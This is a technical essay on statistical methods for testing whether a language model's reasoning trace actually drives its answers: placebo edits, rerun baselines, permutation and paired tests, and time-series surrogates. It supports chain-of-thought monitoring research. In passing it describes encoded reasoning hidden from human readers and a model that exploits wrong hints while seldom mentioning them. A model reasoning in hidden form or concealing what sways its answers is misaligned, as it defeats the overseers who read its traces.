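# Null Baselines for Testing Whether Reasoning Traces Drive a Model's Answers

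## What a trace test measures and why it needs a null baseline

Large language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer a question. These steps are called the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Given an algebra problem, a model may restate the quantities, set up an equation and solve it before stating the answer. The model could have determined the answer from the question alone and then written steps to fit, even though the trace reads like an account of how it got there.

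The difference matters because people propose to oversee AI systems by reading their traces. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend investing in such monitoring alongside other safety methods. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says it is typical for one AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls the ability to monitor models a core part of the company's safety cases, and expects trace monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent.

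### The alteration experiment

The standard check is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes with it. Write q for the question, r for the trace and a for the answer. The model works in two stages. It writes a trace, r ~ p(r | q), and it then reads question and trace together and states an answer, a ~ p(a | q, r). The second stage is the readout. In ordinary use the stages run into each other without a visible break. An experimenter separates them by storing r, turning it into an altered trace r̃, and asking the model for a new answer a′ ~ p(a | q, r̃). Over N questions the usual summary is the flip rate,

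F = (number of questions for which a′ ≠ a) / N.

A flip rate belongs to a model together with a particular way of feeding the trace back. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, had models write traces from one version of some source passages and then answer with another version in front of them, one that supported a different answer. Sometimes the stored trace went back in as the model's own thinking, and sometimes as text in a new request with thinking switched off. With identical traces and passages, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b followed the current passages over the old trace in 24.0% of conflicts under the first arrangement and 78.0% under the second. (The order of the inputs also differed, and it explains most of the gap in two of the three models they compared.)

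### The four tests of 2023

The method goes back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They worked mainly with a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question they sampled 100 traces, most three to six sentences long, then asked the model for the single most likely answer. They altered the traces in four ways, each meant to rule out one way a trace can fail to explain an answer. They did not present any of the four as conclusive evidence that a trace is faithful.

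Early answering asks the model for its answer with no trace, then with only the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on. It tests for post-hoc reasoning, meaning reasoning produced after the conclusion was already certain. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the last four made no difference. The trace changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on the easier grade-school science questions.

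Adding mistakes to the trace tests the same thing. A separate model rewrites one sentence to contain an error, the tested model continues the trace from there, and the experimenters compare the new answer with the original. In Lanham and colleagues' example, the rewritten sentence gives the product of the numbers from 1 to 5 as 100 instead of 120, and the final answer becomes 100 too.

Paraphrasing tests for encoded reasoning, where the exact wording of a trace carries information that helps the model but that a human reader cannot see. A second model, with no access to the question, rewords the opening of the trace, and the tested model completes it. If the original wording carried such information, accuracy should drop. Accuracy stayed close to its original level on almost all tasks. An unchanged result counts in the trace's favour here, although it counts against the trace when a mistake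 has been planted.

The filler test replaces the whole trace with rows of dots to check whether the model benefits just from having more text to compute over. The dots did not improve accuracy.

Not all of these designs isolate the readout. After a planted mistake or a paraphrase, the model writes the rest of the trace itself, so an unchanged answer has two explanations. The model may have ignored the faulty sentence, or it may have corrected the error as it continued, which would not show that it disregards its own reasoning. A changed answer is also ambiguous, because the continuation is randomly sampled and some answers would have changed even if the model had continued from the same point with no mistake in place. Lanham and colleagues score planted mistakes and truncation on a scale where 0 means that the answer never changes. Planted mistakes score higher than truncation on all eight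 tasks, with 0.52 against 0.44 on AQuA and 0.07 against 0.02 on the easy science questions, but these scores don't show how much of the difference comes from resampling. The comparison needs a rerun baseline, which measures how often the answer changes when the same question and unaltered trace are run again or, in this design, when the model continues again from the same unaltered sentence.

The paraphrase test is the closest thing to a control for the mistake test, since rewording the reasoning should not change the answer. But Lanham and colleagues measured accuracy in the paraphrase test and changed answers in the mistake test. Accuracy can stay the same even when many individual answers change, if as many become correct as become incorrect.

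### Accuracy, readout and disclosure

Discussions of whether a model "really uses" its trace tend to merge three questions: whether writing a trace improves accuracy, whether a finished trace determines the answer at readout, and whether the trace reports everything that influenced the answer.

Accuracy is a poor guide to the other two measures. In the data of Lanham and colleagues, traces lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a text-completion task, from 71% to 66%, yet truncating them had as much effect there as on the exam questions of MMLU, where traces helped. Traces raised accuracy by about one point on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, but LogiQA still showed the second-highest dependence on them. In the experiment of Li and colleagues, having the trace raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 4.7 points under both arrangements, although the model's tendency to override that trace differed threefold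 between them.

An alteration test on a stored trace measures readout, which is how a model uses a finished trace, but does not show what happened while the model was writing it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, examined both stages in small and medium-sized open models. Fewer than 5% of answers were settled early in the writing, which suggests that the steps helped determine the answer at that stage. When given the finished trace to read, many of the same models followed its stated final answer and made little use of the steps. A readout test alone would therefore class those steps as idle. Garcia also calls for a question-only control before interpreting the effect of an alteration. If a model does as well without a trace as with one, the fact that its answers stay the same under alteration doesn't show which steps carry the reasoning. One three-billion-parameter model scored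 6% on school arithmetic without a trace and 97% with one, so the trace clearly supplied something in that case.

A trace can drive the answer without disclosing every influence on it, and a test of one property doesn't measure the other. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) distinguish ignored reasoning, where the answer does not depend on the trace, from biased reasoning, where an influence such as a user's suggested answer sways the model but goes unmentioned in the trace. They compared ordinary traces with traces in which the model splits the question into subquestions and answers them in turn. Splitting the question tripled the answer's sensitivity to planted errors, from 9.6 to 28.7 points. It also made the model more susceptible to bias, as misleading cues lowered accuracy by 16.0 points, compared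 with 11.3 for ordinary traces.

Later work keeps the two measurements apart. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model that learned during training to exploit wrong hints in arithmetic problems while seldom mentioning them. It treats this as a failure of completeness and uses separate measures for how far the answer depends on the trace. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies an alteration test to traces that had failed a disclosure test because they left out a hint. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts hints into the trace itself and compares 100 responses per question with and without them, since a model can follow a hint without acknowledging it.

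"Faithfulness" has been used to mean all of this. Here it means that the answer causally depends on what the trace says. A trace that is faithful in this sense may omit other influences on the answer. It may also be wrong, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points out when it separates faithfulness from the validity of the steps.

### Semantic and surface dependence

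The phrase "what the trace says" in that definition is ambiguous. An answer depends semantically on a trace if it depends on what the steps assert, such as that the train covers 60 kilometres in an hour or that the second option contradicts the premise. It shows surface dependence if it depends on the trace's length, vocabulary, format or sentence positions, or on a visible answer that the model can copy. Someone who reads traces to oversee a model is relying on semantic dependence.

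Almost any edit to a trace changes both its meaning and its wording. Deleting the sentence "so the journey takes three hours" removes a claim, but it also shortens the trace, changes what the next sentence follows, and may remove the only occurrence of the word "three" or the only statement of the answer. The edited trace may also be an off-distribution input, meaning text unlike anything in the model's training, which can disrupt the model's behaviour whatever the text means. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for prompt edits in *Compared to What?*. In causal inference, every such edit is a compound treatment. It combines the change of interest with incidental changes in wording, and either could cause a shift in the output.

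Many statements of the test omit the null baseline. Nwadike and colleagues say that if a model depends on its steps, then changing a step that should matter should predictably change the answer. That requirement is reasonable, but a changed answer meets it only if an irrelevant change would have left the answer the same. The omission is clearer in the scoring rule in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, which replaces the trace with three dots and counts the trace as faithful whenever the answer changes. A trace therefore counts as faithful even when the dots merely disrupt the model.

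### One flip rate, two conclusions

In an invented example, an experimenter takes 400 questions with stored traces and changes a number in each trace so that the steps lead to a different result. The answer changes in 120 cases, a flip rate of 30%. One reader concludes that the model uses its traces. Another notes that 70% of the answers stayed the same and concludes that it doesn't. To decide between them, the experimenter makes a placebo edit to the original traces for comparison. This is a meaningless change of about the same size in the same place, such as replacing "therefore" with "hence".

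Suppose the meaningless edit changes 20 answers, or 5%. The wrong numbers then account for a further 25 points, and the natural interpretation is that the answers depend on the trace's content. Now suppose the meaningless edit changes 112 answers, or 28%. The gap shrinks to 2 points, with a standard error of about 3 points if the two rates are treated as independent. The model is fragile, and the experiment gives no good evidence that its answers depend on the numbers. The 30% is the same in both cases, but its interpretation depends on the null baseline, which is the result to expect if the feature under test played no part.

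The second outcome is plausible. Yang and colleagues found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers to 919 medical exam questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they paraphrased a single sentence, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of bias. That experiment altered prompts, but Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, report a case involving traces in which the control had a larger effect than the intervention. Cutting a trace in half changed 27.7% of a model's decisions about whether to speak up in a conversation, while neutral filler of matching length changed 40.3%.

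A gap of 2 points would not prove that the model ignores its numbers, either. Suppose 110 of the 120 changed answers had moved to exactly the result that the wrong number implies, while the answers that changed after the harmless edit were scattered over all the options. The wrong number would then be influencing the answers, but the flip rate would not show it. The flip rate also misses shifts too small to change the answer, such as Yang and colleagues' example of a model whose probability for "yes" drops from 0.95 to 0.85.

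The lack of a baseline can also make a trace look unfaithful. In a second study, Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes by how often each gave the same answer with and without a trace, and took frequent agreement as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on open models and found that weak models often give the same answer both times because they favour a particular letter, whatever the question. As a baseline, they shuffled the answer options, asked again without a trace, and counted how often the model picked the same letter. Dividing the original score by this rate removed much of the small models' apparent unfaithfulness.

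Their correction introduced a new problem, however. The corrected score tracked accuracy closely across models (R² of 0.74, against 0.025 before), and they doubted whether it measured faithfulness at all. Part of that link comes from dividing by the baseline. When four options are shuffled, a model that knows the answer follows the correct option and repeats its old letter only about a quarter of the time, while a model that always picks A repeats it every time. If neither model ever changes its answer when it writes a trace, the one that knows the answer scores 4 for unfaithfulness and the one that always picks A scores 1, a difference due entirely to the baseline.

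## When a permutation test is valid for a language model's answers

A placebo edit gives a baseline flip rate, but two flip rates will rarely match exactly even if the edits have the same effect, because models usually sample their answers. The researcher therefore needs to know how large a gap chance alone would produce. A permutation test estimates this by rearranging the data, without assuming that the results follow a particular distribution, such as the normal.

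*Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) recounts the experiment Ronald Fisher used to introduce the idea in 1935. A colleague claimed to be able to tell whether someone had poured milk into tea or tea into milk. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and presented them in random order. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight cups, so if the colleague could not tell the difference, the probability of a perfect score was 1/70, or about 1.4%.

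The reasoning rests on exchangeability. Results are exchangeable if their joint probability stays the same whatever order they come in. When the null hypothesis makes the results exchangeable, a researcher can compute a statistic from the real data, compute it again for M random rearrangements, and see where the real value falls among the recomputed ones, which form the reference distribution. If b of them are at least as extreme as the real value, then

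p = (1 + b) / (M + 1).

This formula controls false positives because, under the null, the real value is one of M + 1 exchangeable values, so without ties it is equally likely to take any rank. With M = 99, p is 0.05 or less only when the real value is among the five most extreme of the 100, which happens with probability 5/100. Ties can only raise p, so they make the test more conservative.

The 1 in the numerator counts the real data as one of the arrangements. Leaving it out gives b/M, which is an unbiased estimate of the tail probability, but *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that using it as a p-value produces too many false positives. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, b/M is at or below the threshold when b is 0 or 1, which happens 2 times in 21 under the null, or 9.5% of the time. The error matters most when there are many tests. In the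 paper's example, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. About 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them. The same would happen if someone tested 30,000 reasoning traces one by one.

With M draws, the correct p-value can't fall below 1/(M + 1), so a test at the 5% level needs at least 19 draws. A very small reported p-value is often just the smallest value that the number of draws allows. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) states that its reported values of 0.005 mean p ≤ 1/201. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a p of 10⁻⁴ as the resolution floor of a test with 10,000 permutations.

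### Why the answers are exchangeable when the traces are not

This argument fails for the text of a trace because it requires a shuffled trace to be as probable as a real one. A model doesn't write "so the journey takes three hours" before it has mentioned a journey, and a reader could usually pick the original out of a hundred shuffled versions. A test that ranked traces by fluency would reject the null hypothesis almost every time, but it wouldn't measure how the model uses the trace.

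The solution is to treat the answers as the data. Fix a question q and a stored trace r. Choose the features to preserve, and let S be the set of all traces that share those features with r. If the researcher shuffles sentences, S contains every ordering of the sentences in r. The invariance null is the hypothesis that the model's answer distribution is the same for every trace in S:

p(a | q, r′) = π(a) for every r′ in S.

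The distribution π can take any form, and the researcher doesn't need to know it. The experiment then has two steps. The researcher draws surrogates r̃₁, …, r̃_M from S without looking at any answers. The model then answers once from each trace, in separate runs, giving a₀ from the original and a₁, …, a_M from the surrogates. Given the traces, the joint probability of the answers is

p(a₀ | q, r) × p(a₁ | q, r̃₁) × … × p(a_M | q, r̃_M) = π(a₀) × π(a₁) × … × π(a_M).

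The left side is a product because the runs are independent, and the right side follows from the invariance null. Reordering the answers leaves the right side unchanged, so the answers are exchangeable. If the researcher scores every answer by the same rule, the score of a₀ is equally likely to take any rank among the M + 1 scores, and the p-value formula applies. The difference in fluency between the original and the surrogates does not affect the test's validity, because the calculation takes the traces as given and does not use their probabilities.

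This also relaxes a requirement of ordinary permutation tests. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that such tests hold their level when the rearrangements form a group, meaning that undoing a rearrangement or combining two of them gives another member of the set. Researchers have used sets that lack this property, such as "balanced" permutations, and obtained too many false positives. Hemerik and Goeman contrast permutation tests with Monte Carlo tests, which compare the data with fresh, independent draws from the null distribution. Under the invariance null, every surrogate answer is such a draw from π, so the trace test works like a Monte Carlo test and the surrogates need not form a group. The surrogates also need not be equally likely, although how the researcher draws them affects which departures from the null the test can detect.

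The test is exact in the sense that it is valid for any sample size and any π. In practice it is usually conservative, because answers come from a short list of options, which produces many ties. With one question and a score of 1 for a correct answer, a wrong a₀ scores no higher than any other answer, so p is 1. Hemerik and Goeman describe a random tie-breaking rule that makes the false-positive rate exactly equal to the chosen level.

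Pooling questions also reduces the ties. Suppose a model answers 200 questions once from the original traces and gets 150 right. The researcher then runs 99 rounds, each with a new surrogate for every question, and the number correct ranges from 118 to 141. No round reaches 150, so p = 1/100. The null hypothesis is that invariance holds for all 200 questions.

### Two ways to lose exchangeability

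The scoring rule must treat a₀ like every other answer. The flip rate does not, because it compares each answer with a₀, which never differs from itself. The fix is to keep the answer from an earlier run as a fixed reference, draw a new a₀ from the unaltered trace, and count how often the new a₀ and the surrogate answers each differ from the reference.

Selecting questions by a₀ has a similar effect. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 80% of the time, with or without shuffled traces, and a researcher keeps only the questions it first answered correctly. Accuracy then appears to fall from 100% to 80% after shuffling. Huang and Zhang (2026) observed this kind of reversion in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, a study of how models respond to a user who disagrees. They sometimes inserted into the conversation an answer that the model itself gave only in a minority of runs. When the user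 then mildly disagreed, nine of ten models returned to their usual answer 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points more often than without the remark. They did so almost regardless of what the user said, and Huang and Zhang attribute most of this reversion to the model's own answer distribution.

Drawing a₀ again after selecting the questions restores exchangeability, but the selected questions may still differ from the rest. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured how often a model's answer changed appropriately after an edit to an arithmetic problem. For the model GLM-5.3, keeping only the cases with a correct original answer raised this rate by 7.4 points. The gap equals Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1), where A records an appropriate change and C a correct original answer, so it disappears only when the two are uncorrelated. Differences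 in the number of operations per problem accounted for 42.8% of the gap. Pan and Pan advise researchers to use all the traces when they can score every one.

### What a rejection establishes

Rejecting the invariance null means that the answer depends on something the surrogates destroyed, but the test can't identify what. Shuffling sentences breaks the order of the argument. It also disrupts the flow of the prose, separates words like "this" from what they refer to, and puts a different sentence last. Any of these changes could affect the answers, so a significant result with shuffled traces could come from a model that follows the argument or from one that merely reacts badly to disordered text.

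An edit that pushes a model out of its usual way of reasoning could reverse many of its decisions, whatever the edited sentences meant. Mendi and Bent's experiments on when an assistant should speak up in a conversation suggest how large this effect could be. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B spoke up at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% with reasoning on. Huang and Zhang found a milder effect from text that contained no argument. In some models, a written rationale made an answer more resistant to a user's disagreement, and filler text of the same length that merely asserted careful deliberation provided much of the same protection.

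Preserving more features in the surrogates leaves fewer possible explanations for a rejection. If the surrogates keep fluency as well as vocabulary and length, none of these can explain it. Researchers who study time series use surrogate data in the same way.

### Exact probabilities and the size of an effect

Many open models provide the probability of each answer as well as a sampled answer. Using these probabilities removes the sampling noise, but it also makes the invariance null almost useless. A model computes its output probabilities from every token in its context, so replacing the original trace with a surrogate will nearly always change them, if only slightly. For example, an answer's probability might change from 0.8312 to 0.8309. Even a difference this small makes the null false if taken literally, so a significance test is unnecessary.

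Scores built on exact probabilities inherit this problem. *LIFT* (2025) replaces one step of a trace, lets the model write the rest again, and computes

s = log p(original answer | original trace) − log p(original answer | altered trace).

A score of s means that the altered trace makes the original answer eˢ times less likely. *LIFT* interprets a positive score as successful disruption, but a score of 0.01 corresponds to a drop of only about 1% in the answer's probability.

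A researcher could still rank the original trace's probability among those of the surrogates and apply the p-value formula. A low p-value would be evidence against the hypothesis that the original is a random draw from the surrogate set, but the researcher already knew that hypothesis was false, because the model wrote the original and the researcher scrambled the others. The rank usefully describes how unusual the original is, but the guarantee derived above doesn't apply to it.

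Always taking the most likely answer creates the same difficulty. The answer is then a fixed function of the trace, so one flip is enough to refute strict invariance, even though the probabilities may have moved only slightly, such as from 51/49 to 49/51. Huang and Zhang found that a mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where a model's answers were divided than on those where it always answered the same way. A flip rate therefore depends partly on how many questions in the set have nearly tied answers.

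Sampling answers only delays the problem, because a large enough sample makes any difference significant. About 26,000 answers per condition give an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% level, a fall in an answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.79, which few overseers would care about. Across 75 groups of prompts in Nadaf's study of fine-tuning, the first step of training on insecure code pushed a model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the same code with an educational framing. The p-value was 10⁻⁴, the lowest the test could give, but the standardised effect was 0.075 on a scale from −1 to 1, and Nadaf calls it consistent rather than large. The difference did not carry over to the answers that the models wrote after 375 steps. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of those answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code, against 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational version.

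The main result of a trace test should be the size of the change in the answer distribution, with an interval around it. Researchers can compare that size with the change that a harmless edit produces and with the smallest change that would matter for their purpose, which they should choose beforehand. They should use the p-value only to rule out sampling noise as the explanation for the change.

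### The rerun baseline

Sampling noise also sets a floor under the flip rate. Suppose a model gives answer k with probability π_k after reading a particular trace, and the researcher runs the same question and trace twice. Both runs give answer k with probability π_k × π_k. Adding this up over all possible answers gives the probability that the runs agree, so the probability that they differ is

R = 1 − Σ π_k².

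For a model that splits its answers 80/20, R = 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32, so the answer changes in 32% of reruns even with no alteration. The rate is 9.5% for a 95/5 split and 50% for an even split. The 30% flip rate in the earlier example of wrong numbers could come entirely from rerunning the model.

The baseline has to be computed for each question separately and then averaged. If a model always gives the same answer to half of the questions and splits 60/40 on the other half, two runs of the same question will give different answers 48% of the time on the second half and 24% of the time on average. Pooling the answers first would give an 80/20 split between the model's usual and unusual answers, and an expected rate of 32%.

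A few repeated answers per question are enough to estimate R. Putting the observed shares into the formula gives too low an estimate, because it also compares each answer with itself. Calculating the share of answer pairs that differ, without pairing any answer with itself, corrects this. For example, if ten answers split eight to two, 16 of the 45 pairs differ, so the estimate is 36% rather than 32%.

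The rerun must also repeat the same stage as the alteration, because a model may reach different answers when it writes new traces yet give nearly the same answer each time it reads one finished trace. Huang and Zhang compared two similar baselines. One assumed that the model answers afresh, ignoring the answer already in the conversation. The other kept that answer and deleted only the user's objection. On moral questions, models changed their answers less often with the earlier answer kept than the first baseline predicted, because that answer anchored them. One model's rate of change without any objection still reached 26% on the deeper arithmetic problems. Huang and Zhang subtract this control rate from the rate of change after an objection.

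Subtracting the rerun baseline from the flip rate can miss a real effect. If the altered trace changes the probability of answer k from π_k to ρ_k, the expected flip rate is 1 − Σ π_k ρ_k. Suppose the original split is 80/20 and the alteration makes the model choose the more common answer every time. The flip rate is then 20%, which is 12 points below the rerun baseline, even though the alteration affected the model. If the original split is even between two answers, the flip rate is 50% however the alteration shifts probability between them. A flip rate above the rerun baseline is therefore evidence of an effect, but a rate at or below it does not rule out an effect. Comparing the answer distributions directly, or the probability of one answer chosen in advance, avoids this problem.

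### The question as the unit of analysis

Answers to the same question tend to resemble one another, so they provide less evidence about how the model treats traces in general than the same number of independent answers would. If the m answers to each question have an average correlation of c, the variance of the overall mean is 1 + (m − 1)c times what it would be for independent answers. For example, an experiment with 400 questions, ten surrogates per question and five answers per surrogate produces 20,000 answers, or 50 per question. With a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 15.7, and the 20,000 answers carry about as much information as 1,270 independent ones.

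Several recent studies follow this rule. *SIFT* (2026), which trains a detector of unfaithful reasoning, has 14,996 traces but treats the 750 items they came from as the effective sample. Nadaf uses groups of prompts as the unit of inference because different answers to one prompt are correlated. The correction sometimes makes little difference, but a researcher can only find this out by making the comparison. Angdembay and colleagues had about 3.8 traces per question, and when they resampled whole questions instead of traces, one interval changed only from 0.633–0.721 to 0.633–0.726.

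The earlier derivation treats every answer as independent under the invariance null. This permits a larger sample for testing whether the model is invariant on these particular questions, provided the researcher exchanges answers only within a question, because answers to different questions have different distributions even under the null. A conclusion about questions of this kind in general needs variation between questions, which more answers to the same 400 questions can't supply.

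### Paired tests

For each question i, let dᵢ be the share of correct answers with the original trace minus the share with the altered trace. If the two conditions are exchangeable under the null and have the same number of answers, swapping them only reverses the sign of dᵢ. The sign-flip test therefore gives each difference a random sign, recomputes the average, and repeats this M times to build the reference distribution.

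The test may not be exact when the two conditions have different numbers of answers. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time under both conditions, and the researcher compares one answer from the original trace with the average of many surrogate answers. The difference is then about +0.2 in 80% of cases and −0.8 in 20%. Its average is zero, but its distribution is not symmetric, so random sign changes don't reproduce it. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that the test is still approximately valid for testing whether the average difference is zero when the number of units is large.

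With one answer per condition, the sign-flip test for accuracy reduces to McNemar's test. Questions on which both answers are right or both are wrong have a difference of zero, so they don't affect the result. Under the null hypothesis, each remaining question is equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right, independently of the others. If 12 questions go from right to wrong after an alteration and 3 go from wrong to right, the two-sided p-value is 0.035, whether the study had 20 questions or 2,000.

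Pairing answers by question can make the comparison with a placebo edit much more precise. In the earlier example, wrong numbers changed 120 of 400 answers and a meaningless edit changed 112. The gap was 2 points, with a standard error of about 3 when the two rates were treated as independent. But both edits used the same questions. If 100 of the answers changed under both edits, the comparison depends on the 20 that changed only with the wrong numbers and the 12 that changed only with the placebo. The standard error falls to 1.4 points. The p-value is 0.22, so there is still no good evidence of a difference, but the paired test can detect a much smaller difference than the unpaired one.

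A result like this doesn't show that the edits are equivalent. In *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026), a test of memory systems for coding agents, two systems each attempted 60 tasks three times and passed 95 and 89 of their 180 runs. A permutation test that kept the runs of each task together gave p = 0.518, which Singh describes as a failure to reject the null hypothesis, not as equivalence.

### Testing an average effect

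Researchers often want to know whether an alteration changes average accuracy. The hypothesis that it does not is weaker than invariance. Shuffling might raise accuracy by 20 points on half of the questions and lower it by 20 points on the other half, leaving the average unchanged even though the model is not invariant on any question. *Prepivoted permutation tests* (2021) states that permutation tests are exact when the null hypothesis is that the distributions are equal, but are not generally valid when it is only that averages or other parameters are equal, even in large samples.

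McNemar's test avoids the problem if the questions are a random sample. Each difference is −1, 0 or 1, so if the mean difference is zero, 1 and −1 are equally likely. The problem arises mainly when the researcher compares separate groups of questions, for example because different teams tested the original and altered traces, and each question's score is something like a log-probability or an average over many answers. Let the groups have m and n questions and variances σ₁² and σ₂². The true variance of the difference in means is σ₁²/m + σ₂²/n. When the means are equal, random relabelling produces a variance of about σ₁²/n + σ₂²/m in large samples, with each variance divided by the other group's size.

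The resulting error can be large. Suppose scores on 50 questions with original traces have a standard deviation of 0.4, while scores on 500 questions with altered traces have a standard deviation of 0.1. The true standard error is 0.057, but relabelling gives 0.023. A test at the nominal 5% level would then find a difference in about 43% of studies in which the two averages are equal. Ritzwoller and colleagues also point out that when one average is slightly higher, the test can reject nearly as often in the wrong direction, so a researcher could report that an alteration lowers accuracy when it slightly raises it.

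*Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (Chung and Romano, 2013) corrects this by dividing the difference by its estimated standard error and recomputing both in every permutation. The test remains exact when the two distributions are identical and becomes approximately valid for testing whether the averages are equal when the distributions differ. Equal group sizes also remove the problem for means, but not for medians. Chung and Romano simulated two groups of 401 observations with the same median and different spreads. At the nominal 5% level, the ordinary permutation test rejected 22% of the time and the corrected test 5%. With groups of 13 and 21, however, even the corrected test rejected about 15% of the time.

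## Surrogate data in time-series analysis and its counterpart for text

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as daily share prices or a sleeping patient's breathing rate. Some irregular series come from chaotic systems, which follow fixed rules but produce output that looks like noise. One way to look for chaos is to estimate a series' dimension, roughly the number of variables needed to describe the system, and treat a low value as a sign of chaos. But a short, noisy series can give a low estimate without any chaos, just because each value resembles the one before it.

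Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992), in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, dealt with this problem by supplying a null baseline. The researcher first names a simple process that might explain the data. A computer then generates many surrogates, which here are artificial series that obey this process and share chosen features with the data, such as the mean and variance. Finally, the researcher computes the same statistic, for example the estimated dimension, for the data and for every surrogate. If Q is the value for the data, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the surrogate values, then

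significance = |Q − μ| / σ.

Many of these statistics aren't normally distributed, so Schreiber and Schmitz (2000), in *Surrogate time series*, advise ranking the data among the surrogates instead, as in the permutation tests described earlier.

Theiler and colleagues showed why the comparison matters by simulating a system they knew to be chaotic, with a dimension of about 3. They first sampled it so often that neighbouring values were almost identical. The estimated dimension levelled off at a low value, which a researcher could easily have taken as proof of chaos. But the estimate for the surrogates, which came from a non-chaotic process, levelled off at a low value too, so the first result was an artefact even though the system was chaotic. When Theiler and colleagues sampled the same system thirty times less often and improved the estimate, the data differed clearly from the surrogates.

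With the surrogates, the group also found a fault in its standard method of estimating the Lyapunov exponent. A positive exponent means that small differences in a system's starting point grow over time, which is a hallmark of chaos. The method often gave positive values for the non-chaotic surrogates, so the group stopped using it in the study.

### Random shuffles and phase randomisation

The simplest surrogate is a random shuffle, which keeps every value but destroys the order. The null hypothesis is that the values are independent draws from a single distribution. Economists used shuffling in the 1980s to look for structure in stock returns. Rejecting this null shows only that the order matters in some way. A slow drift, or the tendency of warm days to follow warm days, is enough to cause a rejection, so a rejection is not evidence of chaos.

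A better baseline would keep this resemblance between nearby values. Autocorrelation measures it, as the correlation between a series and a copy of itself shifted by a given number of steps. Phase randomisation preserves it by means of a Fourier transform, which rewrites the series as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency, an amplitude (its height) and a phase (where its peaks fall). The researcher keeps every amplitude, gives every wave a new random phase, and adds the waves together again. If |S_k| is the amplitude at frequency k and α_k is the new phase, value n of the surrogate is

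s̃_n = (1/√N) Σ_k |S_k| e^(iα_k) e^(−2πikn/N),

where N is the length of the series. Opposite frequencies receive opposite phases, so that the result contains only real numbers. The squared amplitudes make up the power spectrum, which determines the autocorrelation, so the surrogate has the same autocorrelation as the data.

The null hypothesis is now that the series came from a linear Gaussian process, in which each value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus normally distributed random noise. The mean, variance and autocorrelation describe this process completely, so surrogates with the same mean, variance and autocorrelation preserve everything the null specifies.

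Rejecting the null can still be misleading. Hormone concentrations can't be negative, but a Gaussian process sometimes produces negative values. We therefore know the Gaussian null is false before the test, and rejecting it doesn't help us understand how the hormone level changes over time.

The Fourier transform also treats the series as a loop in which the last value leads back to the first. Schreiber and Schmitz simulated 1,500 values from a linear process whose first and last values were far apart. The jump between them accounted for only 0.45% of the total power, but randomizing the phases spread it along the whole surrogate as a fine jitter absent from the data. A test could detect this jitter and reject a true null hypothesis. Cutting the series to a stretch of 1,350 values with matching ends removed the problem.

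### Preserving the values and the spectrum together

Many real series aren't Gaussian simply because of how the instrument records them. An instrument might report the exponential of the underlying quantity, which stretches the high values and compresses the low ones. The amplitude-adjusted method of Theiler and colleagues allows for this. It draws N random numbers from a normal distribution and arranges them in the same rank order as the data, so that the largest number takes the position of the largest measurement. It randomises the phases of this Gaussian series, then rearranges the original measurements to follow the rank order of the result. The surrogate contains exactly the original values and has approximately the original spectrum. The null hypothesis is that the data come from a linear Gaussian process transformed by a fixed function that preserves the order of values.

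The approximation can be poor for short, strongly correlated series. The surrogates' spectrum comes out too flat, too much like that of white noise, and this difference alone can lead a test to reject the null. In *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests*, Schreiber and Schmitz (1996) proposed a more general test that allows for such rescalings. Their iterative method corrects most of the error by alternating two steps. The first restores the original Fourier amplitudes while keeping the surrogate's current phases. The second replaces the resulting values with the original ones, matched by rank. The procedure stops when the rank order no longer changes. The surrogate then has exactly the original values, and its spectrum is usually close to the original.

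Even when surrogates match the data well, a rejection can be hard to interpret. All these null hypotheses assume stationarity, meaning that the process behaves the same way throughout. In their review, Schreiber and Schmitz simulated a linear process and gave it a single large kick near the end. The iterative method turned the resulting spike into many small ones spread across the surrogate. Two statistics then rejected the null at the 1% level, although the process was linear apart from the kick. A researcher could easily have mistaken the effect of this one outside event for nonlinear dynamics.

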